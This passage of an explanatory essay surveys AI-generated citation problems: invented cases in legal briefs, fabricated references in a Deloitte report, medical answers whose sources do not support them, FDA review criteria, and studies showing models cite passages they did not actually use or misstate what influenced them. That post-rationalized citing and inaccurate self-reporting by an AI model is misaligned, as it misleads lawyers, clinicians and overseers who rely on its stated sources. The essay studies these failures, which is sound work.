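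A model that can search does better if it opens the case. Feldman defended his *Himmelstein* citation with a Google Scholar screenshot that listed a real case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC*. That case had a different volume and page number from his citation, and it concerned the Fair Credit Reporting Act, not the New York consumer statute he was arguing about. A program that compared only names might well have approved the citation. Opening volume 908 at page 49 would have exposed the error in a minute, and that check works however the brief was written.

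### Counting the cases

Charlotin's database is the usual source for the size of the problem. It listed 1,455 decisions on May 17, 2026. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news report from that June, put the total at 1,600 from 35 countries and warned that a crowd-sourced list cannot be definitive. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the download and found 2,184 decisions as of October 10, of which 1,492 were American. The database has grown by about five entries a day since May, but the pace of new decisions may be lower because contributors can also send in older ones.

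Charlotin includes a decision if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and sometimes if AI use was only alleged. The CPS judgment would be a borderline entry because it does not mention AI. Lee's (2026) separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in October by counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The database gives a minimum number of cases. Courts in dozens of countries have dealt with the problem, and warnings have not stopped it. Vaquill found that the number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers were using AI in those years, but judges and opponents were also looking harder for fakes, and the count can't show how much each contributed to the rise. It also can't be used to calculate an error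 rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain correct AI-written text or unnoticed fakes.

The entries are also a poor guide to which product is most dangerous. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 don't identify the tool. ChatGPT is named most often in the rest, but it also has a great many users. Not every entry represents a punishment. Courts imposed a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587, and where there was a dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

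### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Legal publishers now sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation over their own collections of cases. This should largely prevent invented cases, because the model can copy a citation from a document in its context. The first major independent test was *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford. They put 202 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, and legal experts graded the answers. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the products' range as evidence that retrieval does not solve the problem.

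They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded". An incorrect answer gets the law or the facts wrong. For example, they asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but one tool accepted the false premise and added more errors. A misgrounded answer cites a real source that does not support its claim. Suppose Feldman had cited the real Comcast case, with the right page number, for his point about New York consumer law. A checker would have had to read the case, not just confirm that it existed, to see that it dealt with a different statute.

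Retrieval may return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court has overruled. It may also find the right case, but the model may then report one side's argument as the court's holding. These errors are harder to catch than an invented case because every link in the answer works.

The tools Magesh and colleagues tested are out of date, so their percentages describe the tools of 2024. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a test of three newer legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search on about 200 American legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. The legal tools scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources, but about the same on accuracy. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results do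 not show whether the products in the Stanford test have improved. Current models would probably score higher.

Mistakes with these products still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The appeals court, quoted by Vaquill, warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". One case does not show how often such errors happen, but lawyers should probably read the cases a specialist tool cites, as they would those cited by ChatGPT.

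### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

No opposing lawyer is paid to check the references in a consultant's report. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that penalizes jobseekers who miss appointments and other obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book she had never written. The review also attributed non-existent work to an academic at Lund University in Sweden, and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment on "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

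Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It removed the false references and the quotation, and the reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. It also disclosed for the first time that the team had used GPT-4o, through a system that the department licensed. The recommendations did not change, and Deloitte and the department both said that the corrections did not affect the review's substance or findings. Deloitte did not say at the time whether the model had produced the errors.

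Rudge objected to how Deloitte had replaced the references. In some places where the original had one invented source, the new version had five or more real ones. He took this to mean that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. But he hesitated to call the whole review illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence. Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Australian Greens, wanted Deloitte to return the entire fee.

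Deloitte could fairly answer that a claim with five real sources is better supported than a claim with one. If the new sources support what the review says, readers can rely on it for those points. But people who look for references to fit a finished sentence tend to find sources that agree with it. Language models can do this too, by writing a claim and then attaching a plausible source. To find out whether a conclusion was justified, the team would have had to look for evidence on both sides and be prepared to change the text.

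American judges have been less forgiving than the department when conclusions are kept after their sources prove to be fake. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill, the court held that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up. In October 2026 a federal appeals court reviewed an order in which a Mississippi judge had relied on invented material, including a non-existent appeal decision and declarations by fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the judge called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected his core reasoning. The appeals court disagreed, threw out the injunction he had gone on to grant and gave the case to another judge. It also thought he had ignored the governing law.

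The High Court could disregard *R v J* because it was able to decide the legal questions itself, whereas readers of Deloitte's review cannot establish its findings of fact themselves. Some of those findings came from Deloitte's own examination of the department's software and records, and a false entry in the reference list does not undermine them. But if a finding came from published research, somebody has to read that research again before relying on the finding.

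## Medical answers whose references do not support them

Checking whether a reference supports a claim requires reading the reference, which is slow for one report and impractical for all the answers that medical chatbots write in a day. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore built SourceCheckup, a program that uses a language model to do the reading. *Nature Communications* published a version of the study in 2025. SourceCheckup goes further than the checks that would have caught Steven Feldman's invented cases, because it tests whether a real page contains what the answer claims.

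### Comparing each statement with each page

The team took 400 web pages from each of three sites: the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where members of the public ask doctors questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, 1,200 in all. In January 2024, the team asked five models these questions, requesting a short answer and a list of sources for each. One model was GPT-4 with web search, and the other four had no search, so they had to write web addresses from what they had learned in training.

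GPT-4 then split each answer into statements that someone could check separately. For example, one answer said that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain genetic mutation develop iron-overload disease, which counts as two statements. The program downloaded every cited page that it could open, and GPT-4 compared each statement with each page. A statement passed if at least one page supported it, even if the model had cited that page for something else. This rule is lenient, but some models list all their links at the end, so nobody can tell which link belongs to which statement.

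Because GPT-4 was marking some of its own answers, the team compared its verdicts with those of three doctors on 284 pairs of statement and source. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors between 81% and 88% of the time, which is still about as often as they agreed with each other. It did not mark Claude 2.1, another company's model, more harshly. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements from the search-enabled answers that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, and agreed with its verdict on 105 of them.

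| Model, January 2024 | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Search eliminated nearly all the dead links but improved support much less. The references still did not support three in ten of the search-enabled model's statements.

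### Why the rate per answer is lower

A doctor acts on the whole answer, and one unsupported dose can matter more than nine supported remarks about symptoms. If an answer has $n$ statements and each has support with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them have it is:

$$P(\text{all supported}) = p^n$$

With ten statements and $p = 0.95$, this comes to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. A developer could truthfully advertise 95% support for a product even though about four in ten of its answers contain at least one unsupported statement. The rate per answer also falls as answers get longer, so it does not fairly compare models that write short answers with models that write long ones.

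Unsupported statements cluster in some of the answers. GPT-4 with search wrote 6.18 statements per answer on average. If each statement independently had a 69.4% chance of being supported, about 10% of answers ($0.694^{6.18}$) would be fully supported, but Wu and colleagues measured 54%. Part of the reason is that more than 20% of the answers listed no sources, which left every statement in them unsupported. If a fifth of answers fail completely, about 87% of the statements in the rest must be supported to produce the observed average, and the same calculation then predicts that about a third of all answers are fully supported. The difficulty of the question probably explains some of the remaining gap. Nearly 80% of the answers to Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with around 30% for the more open-ended Reddit questions.

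This bunching helps a doctor with little time, because finding one unsupported statement is good reason to distrust the others in the same answer.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave in response to 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines. About 49% of the references had no bibliographic errors, but only 8% of the answers had an error-free reference list. About 7% of the references were fabricated.

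### Newer models

The models in SourceCheckup are long out of date. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen newer ones on a stricter task. Each claim had to come with an exact quotation from a clinical guideline, and the quotation had to establish the whole claim without further reading. A model wrote the 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. All fourteen models received the same retrieved sections. These conditions were favourable because the guidelines were known to contain the answers.

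| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support somewhere in the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For the last column, a model searched the retrieved sections for supporting evidence missing from the quotation. Claude Opus 5 does much better in this column. It copied its quotations accurately but often quoted too little. In one answer, it wrote that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer claims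 than GPT-5.4, but it did worse than GPT-5.4 on claims of every length, so length explains only part of the difference.

GPT-5 mini had the best score in the strict test, at 78.3%. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer, so if its failures were independent, a doctor could confirm every claim from the quotations in only about half of its answers. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models that quotations must support every point, most models improved, but a gap remained.

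On the open web the results are worse. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with grading criteria written by doctors. An automatic classifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. It was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. In one case a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

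A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no sources were also more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), even though sources matter more when the risk is high. Much of this difference came from long questions, and it weakened when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at short ones.

The figures of 69% in 2024 and 57% in 2026 do not show that support has got worse. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, whereas SourceCheckup accepted support from any page in the list. Their questions were also long and complicated. They cite another study of AI Overviews, which used simpler non-medical queries and found that only 11% of claims lacked support.

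Most models can now copy a quotation exactly, and when the right guideline is in the context, the better ones now rarely make a claim that the guideline doesn't support. Fabricated references have probably become rarer too, but ChatGPT-5 still invented about 7% of its references in the orthopaedic study.

### Tools sold to clinicians

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Its chief executive has described it as a search engine rather than an "answer engine" (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). Its references seem to be real. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations from 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications, but it did not test whether the references supported the answers.

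There is some evidence that the references in AI-generated medical answers don't always support them. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a library association, describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison study that tested OpenEvidence on drug-therapy questions and found inaccuracies in how it summarized its sources.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five criteria, and its lead was largest on the quality of sources. But the doctors in the main analysis saw the answers without citations, so their ratings of source quality depended on how the text described its evidence. The results were similar for doctors who did see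 the citations. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and the questions came from its own users. A doctor can also prefer an answer without having checked that its references support it.

### What a support check leaves out

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a medical citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. SourceCheckup addresses the first two. An answer that cites a supplement seller's blog and repeats it accurately could pass both.

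Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in AI Overviews with Google's top five ordinary results for the same question. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government health services. The cited pages scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether a page discloses its funding, but the differences were small. These criteria are also only a rough guide to accuracy, since overviews whose sources met more of the transparency criteria were, if anything, very slightly less accurate.

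Missing contrary evidence is harder to measure. Suppose an answer cites a trial in which a drug prevented heart attacks and omits two later trials in which it did not. SourceCheckup would rate the answer as fully supported, and a doctor who opened the cited trial would agree. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* gives an idea of how much a single answer can miss. Two searches of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, found 41 relevant articles, while Perplexity, an AI search engine, needed 44 prompts to find 42. OpenEvidence gave five different searchers the same six articles for a clinical question. That consistency makes an answer easier to reproduce, but a colleague who repeats the question won't see any articles that the first answer missed. The comparison counted relevant articles, not contrary ones, so it doesn't show that the tools tend to leave out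 contrary evidence.

An answer can report a trial accurately and still cite evidence that doesn't apply to the patient. An 84-year-old with failing kidneys, for example, may be nothing like the people in the trial behind a recommended dose. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that work from patient records, partly accounts for this by counting a citation only if the evidence belongs to the right patient, the right hospital visit and a consistent period of time. The location of the search can also matter. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions, and the searches made from the United States matched management guidelines better than the others did.

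Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria and found no relationship between how accurate an overview was and how well its sources supported it. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as the rest. Noise in the two automatic measures could hide a weak relationship, and a very weak one did appear among the short questions. Even so, a high support rate would have been almost no help to a reader deciding which overviews to trust. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific wrong or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made one. One such claim was that a patient could have their blood levels checked every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days.

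### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as test results or guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision rather than dictate it. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently.

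The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The revision replaced a 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA's commissioner said the revision would cut unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first and that the text does not specifically mention artificial intelligence. However, the January 29 version lists "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method a developer might have to describe.

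The FDA recommends more than naming the sources for the fourth criterion. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the January 29 text by the consultancy Innolitics, the software or its labelling should state the intended users and patients and list the medical information the software needs as input. It should also explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and describe the data in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The output should show how the recommendation applies to the specific patient and flag anything missing or unexpected in the input. Developers may take another approach if it still allows independent review.

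Suppose a doctor tells a model that a patient with high blood pressure is 14 weeks pregnant and asks about aspirin. The model recommends 81 mg daily and quotes a named, dated guideline that anyone can open. The answer is well sourced, but it may not point out that the doctor never mentioned allergies or bleeding problems, or explain which group in the guideline the patient belongs to. If the doctor is using a general chatbot, she probably also has no description of how its developer validated it on questions about pregnancy.

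Two FDA examples suggest how the agency would judge such an answer. Software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails because the user cannot get the full study reports and isn't told which studies best match the patient. Software that recommends treatments for kidney failure passes. It identifies the guidelines, explains how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any missing information. An answer with only footnotes looks more like the depression software. For decisions that are not urgent, a specialist tool could plausibly pass if it matched each recommendation to the patient and its maker published validation results.

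The hardest word in the statute to apply is "basis". For the kidney software, the basis is a guideline that the program implements step by step. A language model may not have used the guideline it cites. In that case, the doctor can confirm that the guideline supports the advice, but she has not reviewed what produced the advice. Her check may be enough for her patient, since whether the advice is sound doesn't depend on its source. It is less clear that the check satisfies the statute, and the FDA's examples do not include a chatbot.

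AI Overviews could not use this exemption in any case, because it covers only software for professionals.

### Whether a clinician has time for the review

References are easiest to justify when the alternative is an answer without any. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they checked answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, or by asking the model more questions. Some also looked at the references, and one used Perplexity because it provides them. A doctor can check a dose in seconds if the answer includes an exact quotation from a guideline she knows. If only one statement would change the treatment, she can check the reference for that statement and ignore the others.

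The main objection to checking the citations is the time it takes. The answers that Lotan and colleagues examined had an average of 33 citations each. At thirty seconds per citation, which is optimistic for a research paper, reading them would take more than a quarter of an hour. Doctors in the study by Feng and colleagues spent a median of 127 seconds comparing two whole answers on five criteria. They also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify, with an agreement score of 9% on a scale where zero means chance. Checking does not always give a clear result, either. Doctors in the SourceCheckup study disagreed about roughly one in seven statement-source pairs. Details like the 12 weeks in the aspirin answer are also easy to miss, because the rest of the sentence matches the quotation.

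The FDA accepts part of this argument, since it keeps software for urgent decisions out of the exemption and warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. But a clinician may also have no time to open a source during an ordinary appointment, which is not urgent in this sense. Under the statute, the exemption depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so a product could qualify even if hardly any of its users read the references. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing. It would be reasonable to expect more from the maker of a tool that attaches dozens of references to an answer, such as a trial that includes wrong advice to measure how many clinicians notice it.

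Better design could shorten the doctor's checking. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one against retrieved text. Such a tool could highlight "from 12 weeks" as the only part of the aspirin sentence that the quotation doesn't cover, leaving the doctor a single detail to look up. The checker would also make mistakes, though SourceCheckup suggests that a model can do this job about as consistently as a doctor. The doctor would still have to know about the trials that the answer left out and notice that her patient is allergic to aspirin.

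## Citations to passages the model did not use

A doctor who opens the guideline cited for a recommended dose can see whether it supports the dose, but not whether the model took the dose from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) treats these as separate properties. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model can produce a correct but unfaithful citation by post-rationalization, which means writing the answer from its weights and then attaching a retrieved passage that seems to match.

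Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Germany. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. It may have taken the answer from the document or from its weights, and the text is the same either way. To tell the two apart, someone has to change the passages, run the question again and check whether the answer or the citation changes.

### Planting four words in the wrong passage

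Wallat and colleagues' test starts with an ordinary answer that a model wrote from five retrieved passages. They copy a few words of the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that statement. Then they run the question again with the altered passage in place. The passage that the model originally cited is still there, so a model that cites what it relied on should keep citing it.

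They ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG. When they added the words to a random document, the model cited it for the statement in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example from a much smaller model. Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that contains the answer. Passage 4 described the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

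Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with three search agents (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) that other groups made by training that model further. They gave all four models the same questions, about 500 from each of four datasets, with the same five passages for each question. They also told the models to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

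They improved the test by adding a control, in which they run the question without the planted words. The effect of the planting is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, the base model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 statements (14.0%). The control rate was zero. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt exactly. Because Khan and Bhuyan had switched off random sampling, the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that statement.

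The control is more useful when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked passages that the base model was already citing, so without the planted words it cited the passage in all 69 cases on NQ. With the planted words, it cited the passage somewhere in the answer in 58 of the 69 cases. That figure would look bad without the control, but the planting actually made a citation 15.9 percentage points less likely. Counting only citations attached to the copied statement gives a real effect of 13.0 points.

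The table shows the rates for retrieved passages that the answer had not cited, which was the study's main measure.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. In these datasets, the base model followed the planted words in 145 of 1,123 cases, about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, but the study can't show which difference explains its lower rates.

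The 57% for Command R+ is not directly comparable with Khan and Bhuyan's results. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add a citation to the altered passage without dropping the original one. Wallat and colleagues also counted only the reruns that reproduced the original statement, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which is more than the test shows. It measures how often four words can move a citation away from a good source. In the unaltered run, the model cited the article about Ledger and may well have used it. The test does show that the model sometimes picks a citation by matching words. This is a good reason to doubt its other citations, but it does not show how many of them are unfaithful.

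They also acknowledge that the model could simply be following the prompt, which tells it to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It doesn't fit the Ledger example well, since a plot summary that breaks off at "Heath Ledger plays the" does not say whom he plays.

### Rewards for correct answers

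The three search agents learned through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The agent searches, reads and answers. A program then compares the final answer with a reference answer, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of these rewards depended on citations, so an agent that answered correctly would have received the same reward even if it cited the wrong passage.

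That probably explains why the training made no clear difference. Eleven of the twelve differences between an agent and the base model were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exception was R-Search on RAGTruth, which followed the planted words 3.0 points more often than the base model, but this difference did not hold up when measured in two other ways.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. For Search-R1 on NQ, the plausible change ranges from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2 points. Since the base rate was 14.0%, the training could have cut it by nearly half without the study detecting it.

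The result is also limited by the fixed passages, because an agent that chooses its own might cite them differently. These agents had learned to search again when they lacked evidence, which they could not do here. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates come from partly different questions. A model with 7 billion parameters is also much smaller than the commercial models that lawyers and doctors use, which may be better or worse at citing passages.

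### A second test, and stronger models

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) change a fact in the passages instead of planting words. For example, if the passages and the answer both give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the researchers change 1932 to 1961 throughout the passages and ask again. The model used the passages if it now answers 1961, and took the year from its weights if it still answers 1932.

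This test measures the origin of the answer more directly than planting does, but its results depend heavily on how researchers edit the passages. At first Abbas and colleagues edited only the body of each passage, not the title. A model could then read the old year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have ignored the passage. Correcting this roughly halved their rates.

After the correction, the share of answers that came from the weights rose from 1.2% for the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from another company, reached 15.7%, so size isn't the only factor. The rates also depend on how far the new year is from the old one. The 14-billion-parameter model kept the old year in 8.5% of cases when the change was two to five years, and in 17.6% when it was more than a century.

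In a quarter of cases, that model's answer gave both years and included a warning that the source looked wrong. A professional would welcome such an answer, but it complicates the test. If larger models detect false facts more often, their answers to doctored passages will be weaker evidence of how they treat ordinary passages.

Except for the two smallest models, which often omitted citations, the models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers that came from their weights. This is close to the rate for answers taken from the passages, so readers can infer almost nothing about where an answer came from by seeing a citation.

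Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify these answers with automatic support checkers, which did no better than chance. They argue that such checks must fail because a model that answers from its weights cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is true in ordinary use, where the passage and the weights usually contain the same fact, but it can't explain their own result, because they had removed the original year from every passage. In the 35 cases where one model answered from its weights, the cited passage never contained the year in the answer, so a competent checker should have flagged all 35. The experiment is better evidence that those checkers were poor at detecting a changed date than that such checks must fail.

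Frontier models do badly on the related task of naming the information they relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven of them questions with a user's suggested answer, and asked each to finish with a line naming any information it had relied on. They then reran each question four times without the suggestion. If a model had given the suggested answer and did so at most once in the four reruns, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer in at least three reruns, they counted the suggestion as having no influence.

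GPT-5.5 credited the user's suggestion in 55% of the cases where it was influential, and wrongly credited it in 23% of the cases where it was not. Its average success rate across the two groups was (55% + 77%) / 2 = 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eleven models scored higher, and nine of them credited an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. These figures are not rates of unfaithful citation, because a user's suggestion is not a retrieved passage. They are still a reason not to rely on a current model's account of what it used without checking it.

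Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models on the models' own answers, after correcting the final line of each answer to match what the reruns had shown. Scores on the same measure rose from 49–80% to 85–90%. Models can evidently learn to credit their sources more accurately when the training targets it, which fits the explanation for why rewarding correct answers did not help. The training has to cover the right kinds of information, though, because models trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting other sources.

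Published scores for "citation faithfulness" in frontier models often don't measure whether the model used the passages it cites. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.417 on scientific questions, compared with 0.758 for a system that corrects its citations. The metric checks whether the cited text supports the claims, so a model could score highly even if it wrote every answer from its weights.

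### Measuring use by removing passages

Another approach leaves the facts alone and removes parts of the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the context into sentences, delete a random selection and calculate how probable the original answer still is. After repeating this, usually with 32 or more random selections, they fit a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

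Here $p$ is the probability of the original answer, and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score, and a high score means the answer becomes much less probable without that sentence. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough for one context of 98 sentences.

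An obvious alternative is to remove one passage at a time, but this fails when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose the answer has these probabilities:

| Passages in the context | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Removing either A or B alone leaves the probability at 0.95, but removing both lowers it by 0.75. A measure that removes only one passage at a time would therefore miss their combined effect.

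The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this by averaging over every order in which one could add the passages. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.95 and gets 0.75. If B comes first, A adds nothing. The average for A is:

$$\frac{(0.95 - 0.20) + (0.95 - 0.95)}{2} = 0.375$$

B gets the same share, and the two add up to the full 0.75. The number of orders grows fast with the number of passages (ten passages have more than 3.6 million), so in practice people estimate the average from a sample of orders. ContextCite's random deletions help for a similar reason, because some remove both passages at once.

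The table would look the same whether the model used only passage A, only passage B or both, so a score of 0.375 does not mean that the model took 37.5% of its answer from A. The scores also shrink if the model can answer without the passages. If the probability with neither passage were 0.94 instead of 0.20, each passage would get 0.005, even if the model had taken the answer from one of them.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite's scores could distinguish answers that came from the model's weights from answers that came from the passages. On the one model they tried, the scores did no better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, using the scores to decide which was which would be right 51% of the time. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages worked better, averaging 79% across six models.

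But this comparison mostly detects whether the model could have answered without the passages. One model could produce 220 of the test answers with no passages, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of those 220. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector isn't accurate enough to act on.

Removal is also slow, because the model must run again for each deletion. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid these reruns by using the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each earlier part of the text feeds into the next token. For each sentence of the answer, they add up the attention on each passage, image, or second of audio or video. In their test on the model they used for development, hiding the parts with the highest totals lowered the probability of the answer 77% to 96% as much as hiding the parts chosen by one-at-a-time removal, which needed up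 to 41 extra runs.

They also compared the parts that attention picked out with the parts that the model cited. For answers about documents, hiding the parts picked out by attention had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the cited parts. With a second model, hiding the cited parts had the larger effect, so neither citations nor attention is a reliable guide in every case to what a model used. Asking for citations also reduced accuracy, at least on video, where the first model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 55.3%.

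Users of a commercial chatbot can't run OmniTrace, because the company doesn't release attention weights. But if they can edit the passages, they can plant words or change a fact and ask again.

### What happens inside a model when it cites

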